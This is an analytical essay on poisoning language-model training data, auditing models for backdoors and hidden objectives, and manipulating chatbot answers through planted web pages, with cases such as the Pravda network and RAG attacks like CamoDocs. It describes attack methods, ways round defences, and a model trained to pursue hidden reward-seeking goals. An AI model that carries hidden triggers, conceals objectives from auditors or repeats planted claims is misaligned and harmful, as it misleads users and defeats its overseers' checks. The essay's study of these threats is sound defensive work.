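In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned. This puts methods that look for clusters or outliers at a disadvantage, because they rely on the poison standing out from a clean majority. Their failure here doesn't show that they would fail on a dataset where only a small fraction of the examples had the same poison.

A small proportion of this poison might not work anyway, because Phantom Transfer, unlike the gibberish backdoor, depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A defender can therefore weaken the attack by mixing in clean data, if they have enough that they trust. Someone who posts comments on web pages could not realistically supply 40% of a training set, but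 a company that sells or gives away ready-made answers for fine-tuning could supply all of one.

The attacker also can't be sure that poisoning will work for the chosen target. In a test with 30 public figures as targets, poisoning the largest of three Gemma models raised mentions of the target by 10 percentage points or more for 11 figures, including 54 points for Neil Armstrong. For another 11, including Picasso and George Orwell, the rise was 2 points or less.

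Naming a favourite country is also a mild behaviour. Draganov and colleagues got one small model to claim superintelligence in 100% of answers, compared with 10% after clean training, but they didn't test whether the method could make a model write insecure code or help with a crime. All their experiments used fine-tuning, so the results don't show that such a preference could enter during pretraining or survive later training.

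Another possible warning sign in their results is a low score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 23–36% after training on Gemma's poisoned answers and 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers. A developer who had a similar clean dataset for comparison would probably ask why the score was so low. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, with scores of 56–63% after poisoned training and 70% after clean training.

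These limits make the attack less alarming, but defenders still can't always find the poison by inspecting the data. The judge could not pick it out even when given a description of the attack and its target.

### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

A defender can also ask which examples changed the model most. Influence functions estimate how the model's error on a test example t would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

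I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error, and each gradient ∇L measures how that error changes with the model's parameters. H measures how sharply the total training error curves around the trained model. An example has a large influence if learning from it would strongly affect the model's performance on t.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) tests a defence for models fine-tuned to summarise documents. The attacks altered between 2.5% and 50% of the training summaries, for example by turning positive coverage negative or changing facts. The defence ranks training examples by their influence on the model and checks the top ones for visible faults, such as a summary whose tone doesn't match its source. It then partly reverses the training on the examples it flags. Thota and Nilizadeh report that 85–92% of flagged examples were poisoned and that the defence restored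 about 85% of the model's original behaviour, or 78–82% against attackers who adapted to it. The defence took between a sixth and a quarter as much computation as retraining.

This works only if the poison has an unusually large influence and a visible fault. Phantom Transfer's examples have no obvious fault, and their effect may be spread over thousands of them, with each contributing little. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it can't do so reliably.

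### Questioning the finished model

Auditing the model may reveal a preference that can't be seen in the data. Draganov and colleagues audited models trained on the pro-Reagan data in several ways. They asked direct questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. Where they could, they also wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. Finally, they used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions the model being audited and another scores the conversation.

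Direct questioning flagged all four poisoned models 100% of the time and a clean model 30% of the time, but the auditors usually couldn't tell what was wrong. The judge's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of cases for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma 3 and none for the other two. Petri barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Its default audit rated how much each model needed attention, scoring the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 and the clean one 6.4.

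A 30% false-alarm rate makes this a screening test at best. If one model in 100 were poisoned, the test would flag about 31 of the 100, and 30 of those would be clean. The only control was a version of Gemma 3, so the false-alarm rate for the other three kinds of model is unknown.

The audits did worse on a backdoored version, in which mentioning Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Direct questioning flagged Gemma 3 in 80% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 20%, GPT-4.1 Mini in 10% and OLMo 2 in none, compared with 10% for the control. No audit using this method identified a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The questions didn't contain the trigger, so the answers could reveal little.

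Human auditors with more access have done better. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the scoring system in its training would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Three discovered it using the training data, the model's internal activity and its answers. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. A developer has the same access as the successful teams. But those teams had been asked to find something, and the model's odd habits showed up in ordinary conversation, unlike the effects of a backdoor.

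### Reconstructing the trigger

To find a backdoor, an auditor usually has to find the trigger or something close to it. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers. The organisers poisoned five copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, so that a secret string made the model comply with harmful requests. Contestants had to find strings that made each model's answers as harmful as possible, and they were given a second model that scored the safety of answers. A string could have up to 15 tokens, each chosen from about 32,000 possibilities.

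There were 12 valid entries. One contestant found the string "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed another by an exclamation mark. Together, the winning team's strings lowered safety 91% as much as the real triggers did. On one model, the team's string lowered safety more than the real trigger, although the two shared no tokens. An auditor may therefore not need the exact trigger to learn that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour.

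The two best entries compared the five models, which all came from the same original. Training had made unusually large changes to each model's internal representation of its own trigger tokens, so the comparison let the winners cut the candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several matching models poisoned in different ways. The third-placed team searched without comparing the models and achieved 65% of the real triggers' effect.

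The contest was easier than a real search in other ways. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, and the contestants knew that each model had a backdoor and what it did.

By 2026 researchers had methods that need less of this help. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gets the suspect model to produce text, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and internal attention.

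According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

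The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption on a backdoor whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise, which can be expressed in countless ways. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title and would not have set off the backdoor. The paper's own scoring method ranked that question second, so an auditor who read the top few texts might have had a useful clue, although the first and third were meaningless numbers.

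*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the model. The method uses a fine-tuned model's parameters to rank every token in the vocabulary, and the top-ranked token is often part of the trigger. The result is more credible because Khilar fixed the method before creating some of the triggers it was tested on. But an attacker who knew the method and controlled which parts of the model changed during training could reduce its successes to 0 of 16 without weakening the backdoor.

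That adaptive attack is a serious problem for someone who downloads a model from a stranger, but much less of one for a developer worried about poisoned data, because a poisoner doesn't control training. Public tests of audits often combine these two situations, which may make audits look weaker against data poisoning than they are.

Defenders who find part of a backdoor inside a model can't necessarily remove it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Many features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the change of language. Turning off some features in the main stream of information that passes between the model's layers did suppress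 it.

### Provenance, comparison and cost

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from, when the developer obtained it and what has happened to it since. They let a developer decide which sources to trust, even if nobody can find the poison by reading the data. This might stop Phantom Transfer, because a developer could refuse answers from a teacher model whose instructions it can't check and generate its own instead. Replacing all 52,000 answers in a dataset the size of the one Draganov and colleagues used would cost $52 at a tenth of a cent each.

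Basic records for web pages are also cheap to store. Reflection had 97 billion pages after removing exact copies. If each page's address and date took 100 bytes, the records would take up 9.7 terabytes and cost about $200 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. Keeping the records attached to the text through deduplication and rewriting would take more work.

A web address doesn't show who wrote every word on a page, though. A poisoned comment under a newspaper article would have the newspaper's address, so it would look more trustworthy than it should.

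Developers can also compare a model before and after training. Draganov and colleagues recommend this, citing Minder and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity. A developer who fine-tunes a model already has the earlier version, but an outside auditor may not have it.

For fine-tuning, such comparisons can be cheap. Draganov and colleagues needed about an hour on one high-end chip to fine-tune each of their open models, using a method that updates only a small set of added parameters. A developer that buys data from 20 suppliers could fine-tune 20 versions of its model, leaving out a different supplier each time, and see whether a suspicious preference disappears from one of them. Nobody would need to recognise the poison in the text. At $2 per chip-hour, the 20 versions would cost about $40. Larger models would cost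 far more, and if two suppliers' data contained the same poison, the preference could remain when either one was left out.

In pretraining, there is no earlier model to compare with. Leaving out one source and retraining the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would cost about $8 million. A developer could train small models instead, since the number of documents needed for a simple backdoor barely changes with model size. Training a model with 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens takes about 30 chip-hours, or $60. Splitting Reflection's 9.7 trillion tokens into batches of that size, keeping each website in a single batch, and training a model on each would require about 800 models and cost roughly $48,000.

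This could isolate poison concentrated on a few sites, but if the poison is in comments scattered across thousands of sites, any one batch might contain too little to have an effect. Small models may also be unable to learn more complicated behaviours. And the developer would still have to audit 800 models without knowing the trigger.

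## Manipulating what a model says through the content it retrieves

News reports often confuse training-data poisoning with output manipulation, in which the attacker changes the pages that an assistant retrieves. The difference affects the order in which attacker and defender move, because an attacker can quickly see the effect of changing a retrieved page but not of poisoning training data.

### From question to answer

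Suppose a user asks for a quiet hotel near a particular station. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search component looks for matching text. Many systems use an embedding model, which converts the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers. The component picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The model then writes its answer from these passages. In symbols,

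answer = M(q, the top k passages in D for q)

where M is the model, q is the question, D is the collection that the component searches, and k is the number of passages it returns.

The attacker adds text to the collection the model retrieves from. If that collection is the live web, anyone who can publish a page can do this. The text has to rank high enough to be retrieved for the question and then change the model's answer. An ordinary false claim is enough, so a defence that looks for prompt injections won't detect the attack.

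### Editing the page and trying again

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a page on his own site that named him the champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. According to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not. When some answers suggested that the page might be a joke, Germain added a sentence saying that it wasn't satire, and the chatbots then accepted the claim.

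Like most successful attackers, Germain moved second, because he could revise the page after seeing the answers. An attacker who gets a result each day can make about 30 attempts in a month, while someone who poisons training data and waits for new models to see the results may get two or three in a year.

Software can run much of this loop. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had language models explain which retrieved pages they preferred, turned the explanations into rules, and rewrote pages to follow them. They meant the method to help honest publishers without making answers worse, but a dishonest seller could use it too. *E-GEO* (2025), a study of online shopping, found that one rewriting strategy worked across different products and search assistants. A web page's author may therefore be able to test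 a strategy on one assistant and use it to manipulate another, which was much harder with the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed.

Germain had an easy subject, because no other page discussed his hot-dog record. A false claim about a famous person would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages.

### Planted documents in the laboratory

Researchers have mostly tested these attacks on fixed collections of text. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes the first attack of this kind. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.) The attack planted five texts for each question in a collection of millions, and the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that needed only one text per question.

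In both attacks, the attacker's documents included a copy of the user's question, which helped them rank highly. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *CamoDocs* that this made the attacks easy to stop. Honest pages rarely repeat a user's exact words, so a simple filter can discard any page that does. With the filter in place, every older attack they tried succeeded less than 12% of the time, and accuracy when there was no attack fell by at most about three percentage points.

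They then designed an attack that leaves the question out. For each question, a language model writes some accurate texts and some that support a chosen wrong answer. A program changes up to 30 tokens in each accurate text so that the texts have dissimilar embeddings, then joins each one to a false text. The ten resulting documents don't form the tight group that some defences look for.

The attacker pays for this variety. Jung and colleagues show that, for any group of planted documents,

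average squared distance to the question = average squared distance to the group's centre + squared distance from the centre to the question

Documents that are all very close to the question must also be close to one another. If an attacker spreads them out, some will be further from the question, and the search component may not retrieve them.

Jung and colleagues tested the attack against seven defences, one at a time. The table gives the average success rate across the seven.

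| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.9% | 35.4% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8% | 31.6% | 24.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.6% | 32.4% | 25.9% |

The two commercial models did about as badly as the small open ones on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. But the attack worked far better there than on the other two datasets, where its documents often seem to have ranked outside the top five search results. So 55–62% is probably too high as a general estimate of its success rate against the commercial models. When Jung and colleagues put the question back into the MS-MARCO documents, the average success rate against Qwen doubled to 50%, but the simple filter then caught most of those documents.

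The best defence, TrustRAG, discards groups of very similar documents and any documents that conflict with what the model learned in training. It reduced the attack's success rate on HotpotQA to 24% for GPT-5.4-mini and 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, people often use search because the model can't answer the question without it. On a set of questions about invented news events, with no attack under way, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents and cut Llama's accuracy from 29% to 6%.

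The test conditions were artificial. In each trial, the researchers added 1,000 documents, ten for each of 100 questions, to a collection of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. That is less than 0.04% of the collection, but the component retrieved only five passages per question, so the planted documents could fill all five places. The researchers inserted the documents directly, whereas a real attacker would have to get ten pages past a search engine that ranks pages partly by who published them. The planted text was also strange. One document described a "newer Skype album that features Bit bashing a well-affected musician", and an ordinary spam filter might well reject it.

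The test was harder for attackers than real life in one respect, because they couldn't query the model or the search component and so had none of the feedback that Germain used.

### Paid recommendations

Companies already pay for this kind of influence. The industry calls it generative engine optimisation (GEO), and much of it is ordinary marketing, such as writing clearer product pages. *GEOHunter* (2026) investigates a less innocent case, a network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients on three large Chinese platforms where anyone can post. The study linked 1,985 accounts and about 466,000 apparent placements to the network.

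Across nine American and Chinese assistants, this network supplied between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. That is a lot for one operation. On eight of the assistants, the network's clients appeared in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading companies in the same categories. The 52% is harder to interpret because a company that can afford a long campaign may already be well known. A better test would compare the same company's rate before and after it paid.

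Researchers can make that comparison in laboratory tests. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents pages about flawed products, both in their original form and rewritten in 22 ways meant to appeal to a model. The largest effect they found, across 600 cases, was a rise of 83.2 percentage points in the share of flawed products that the agents recommended. The test began after retrieval, so the seller didn't have to compete for a place in the search results.

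The manipulated answers can concern more serious subjects than shopping. Jurnalul's *Cum faci AI-ul să mintă* reports that the BBC found people using Germain's technique to play down the risks of health supplements and to influence answers about pensions.

Professionals can be misled too. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes how Google's AI answers convinced him that he had missed something major as he was finishing an investigation for ProPublica. The answers drew on a real company's fictional website. The phone numbers listed for a supposed multinational oil-storage business also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston and a taxi service near Dallas.

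### The Pravda network

The best-known political case is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites unconnected to the newspaper of that name. It republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources in dozens of languages, and few people visit it. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They found that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time.

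The audit collected 450 answers using 15 false stories and several styles of prompt. According to Tweakers' *Russisch netwerk kan AI-chatbots beïnvloeden met nepnieuws*, the chatbots debunked the false story in 48% of answers and gave no information in 18%.

A group of academics got a much lower figure seven weeks later. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified.

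| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Stories or questions | 15 stories | 13 questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33% | 5% |

Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts, that it used obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation. The first two complaints are a good reason not to apply the 33% figure to ordinary users. The third is harder to judge because NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked claims.

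The 5% isn't a general rate either. It comes from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so replacing a few of them could have changed it a lot. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard, and three were about famous claims that the press had thoroughly debunked.

None of those three famous claims led a chatbot to cite Pravda. Almost all of the 34 citations came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as questions about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was a "data void", a subject on which good sources have published little, rather than successful manipulation by Russia.

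That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Someone who publishes millions of articles would expect to succeed first on topics nobody else has written about. Lawfare, a site about security and law, describes propagandists exploiting such gaps by repeating a claim on many fringe sites until chatbots pick it up. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. Their results are good evidence that the network rarely changes answers about well-covered events, but they don't show that it has no effect.

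The subject of a question also matters, and a lack of coverage may not explain why. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) investigated how often chatbots cite Russian state media. Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, reports that questions about NATO or peace talks produced links to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees. NATO is widely covered, although *Talking points* also lists data voids as a cause.

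The most useful recent measurement is from August 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false claims from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The test covered six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

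The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search engines did. NPR's standard was generous to the search engines, since it counted one as failing only if every relevant link on its first page was false. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

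This suggests that reading retrieved pages can help a model resist propaganda as well as spread it, because a search that finds a false article may also find one that debunks it. It doesn't show that chatbots have improved since 2025, because the questions and the scoring were different.

### Training or retrieval

Reports about Pravda often confuse retrieved data with training data. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza's headline was *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

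The simplest way to check whether a false answer came from retrieval or training is to ask the same model the same question with search switched off. Timing also helps, since a model can't have learned in training about events after its training data ends. In NewsGuard's second audit, in August 2025, chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers, about twice the rate of a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained live web search, which points to retrieval as the main cause.

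Some Pravda pages have also reached the sources of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab says that this will "almost certainly" skew future models, but it couldn't test that because the large open model it used was trained on data that predates most of the pages. The 40,000 pages would also make up only one in 50,000 of the pages in a single Common Crawl release, and they cover many different claims.

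DFRLab found that the model could complete an article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word when given the opening sentence. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model couldn't reproduce text from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when a user asks about them.

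| Case | Main evidence | What was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Germain's hot-dog page | Answers changed within a day | Retrieval |
| Promotional articles in China | Assistants cited the articles | Retrieval |
| Pravda claims in the 2025 audits | Some answers cited Pravda sites | Mostly retrieval, though models could have learned the older stories in training |
| NPR's test | The claims were at most eight months old | Almost certainly retrieval |
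| Pravda pages in Common Crawl | Copies in the archive | Possible training data, with no known effect on a model |
| RT article | A model recited it without searching | Training |

The strongest evidence that manipulation changes answers therefore comes from retrieval. It says little about how easily the same attackers could poison a model.

### How defenders contain it

Search engines have dealt with similar tricks since the 1990s. Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page, so site owners filled their pages with popular search terms. When Google gave more weight to links from other sites, people began to sell links. Copying a user's question into a planted document is much like filling a page with search terms, and it likewise fails once someone looks for it.

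Assistants can also rank sources by reputation. This stops an unknown website from outranking an established one, but attackers can post on reputable sites or get cited by them. The Chinese network posted on large platforms that also carry plenty of honest writing, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors have cited Pravda sites. *GEOHunter* concludes that defenders need more than an article's text. They also need information about the accounts behind it, such as which ones post together. The platforms have that information, but an assistant's developer may not.

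Requiring several sources to agree would have stopped Germain, who had only one page, but it works less well against 150 websites or 1,985 accounts. RobustRAG, one of the defences that Jung and colleagues tested, guarantees a safe answer only if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are malicious, so the guarantee fails if three out of five are planted. The sources also have to be independent of one another. A strict rule would also exclude true information that only one site has published, such as a village hall's opening hours.

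An assistant could instead warn users when it finds few good sources, as Alyukov and colleagues suggest search engines should do. *E-GEO* found that adding a short instruction to the model's prompt to flag questionable content penalised sellers for obvious manipulation and pushed them towards more honest writing. Neither measure would catch a well-written false claim that appears well supported.

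The greatest advantage of defending against manipulated retrieved content, compared with poisoned training data, is that defenders can remove it quickly without retraining the model. After NPR told Microsoft which questions Bing's summaries had failed on, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions. This fix may not cover other versions of the same questions.

Attackers can move just as quickly. NewsGuard reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. (Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot citing the sites themselves that April, so the block may have been incomplete.)

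Fast removal can still make manipulation unprofitable. Suppose a promotional article costs $20 to place and earns its client $2 a day while assistants keep citing it. The article has to last more than ten days to make a profit. If the platform removes such articles after three days, each one works briefly but loses $14. Spam filters succeed in roughly the same way. They made each sale in the Storm campaign much harder to get, even though they never ended spam. A government that wants to spread a story doesn't need to make a profit, so fast removal would do less to deter the people behind Pravda.

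Assistants may still be at an early stage of this contest. Lily Ray, a search-optimisation specialist quoted in Kurir's *Hakovao sam ChatGPT i Google, i to za 20 minuta*, says chatbots are much easier to fool than Google was a few years ago. She runs a company in the field, which gives her an interest in making that claim, but it is supported by the fact that Germain needed only 20 minutes of preparation. Mistakes may also matter more in a chatbot, because it usually gives one answer instead of ten links that the user can compare.

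A manipulation campaign can also help developers protect their training data, because they can find the pages meant to influence today's answers before they train the next model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose training data excluded domains on lists of known disinformation sites, including the Pravda network. Pravda's operators had exposed their sites by trying to change what chatbots said, but developers would have no such list for a poisoner who stayed out of search results.
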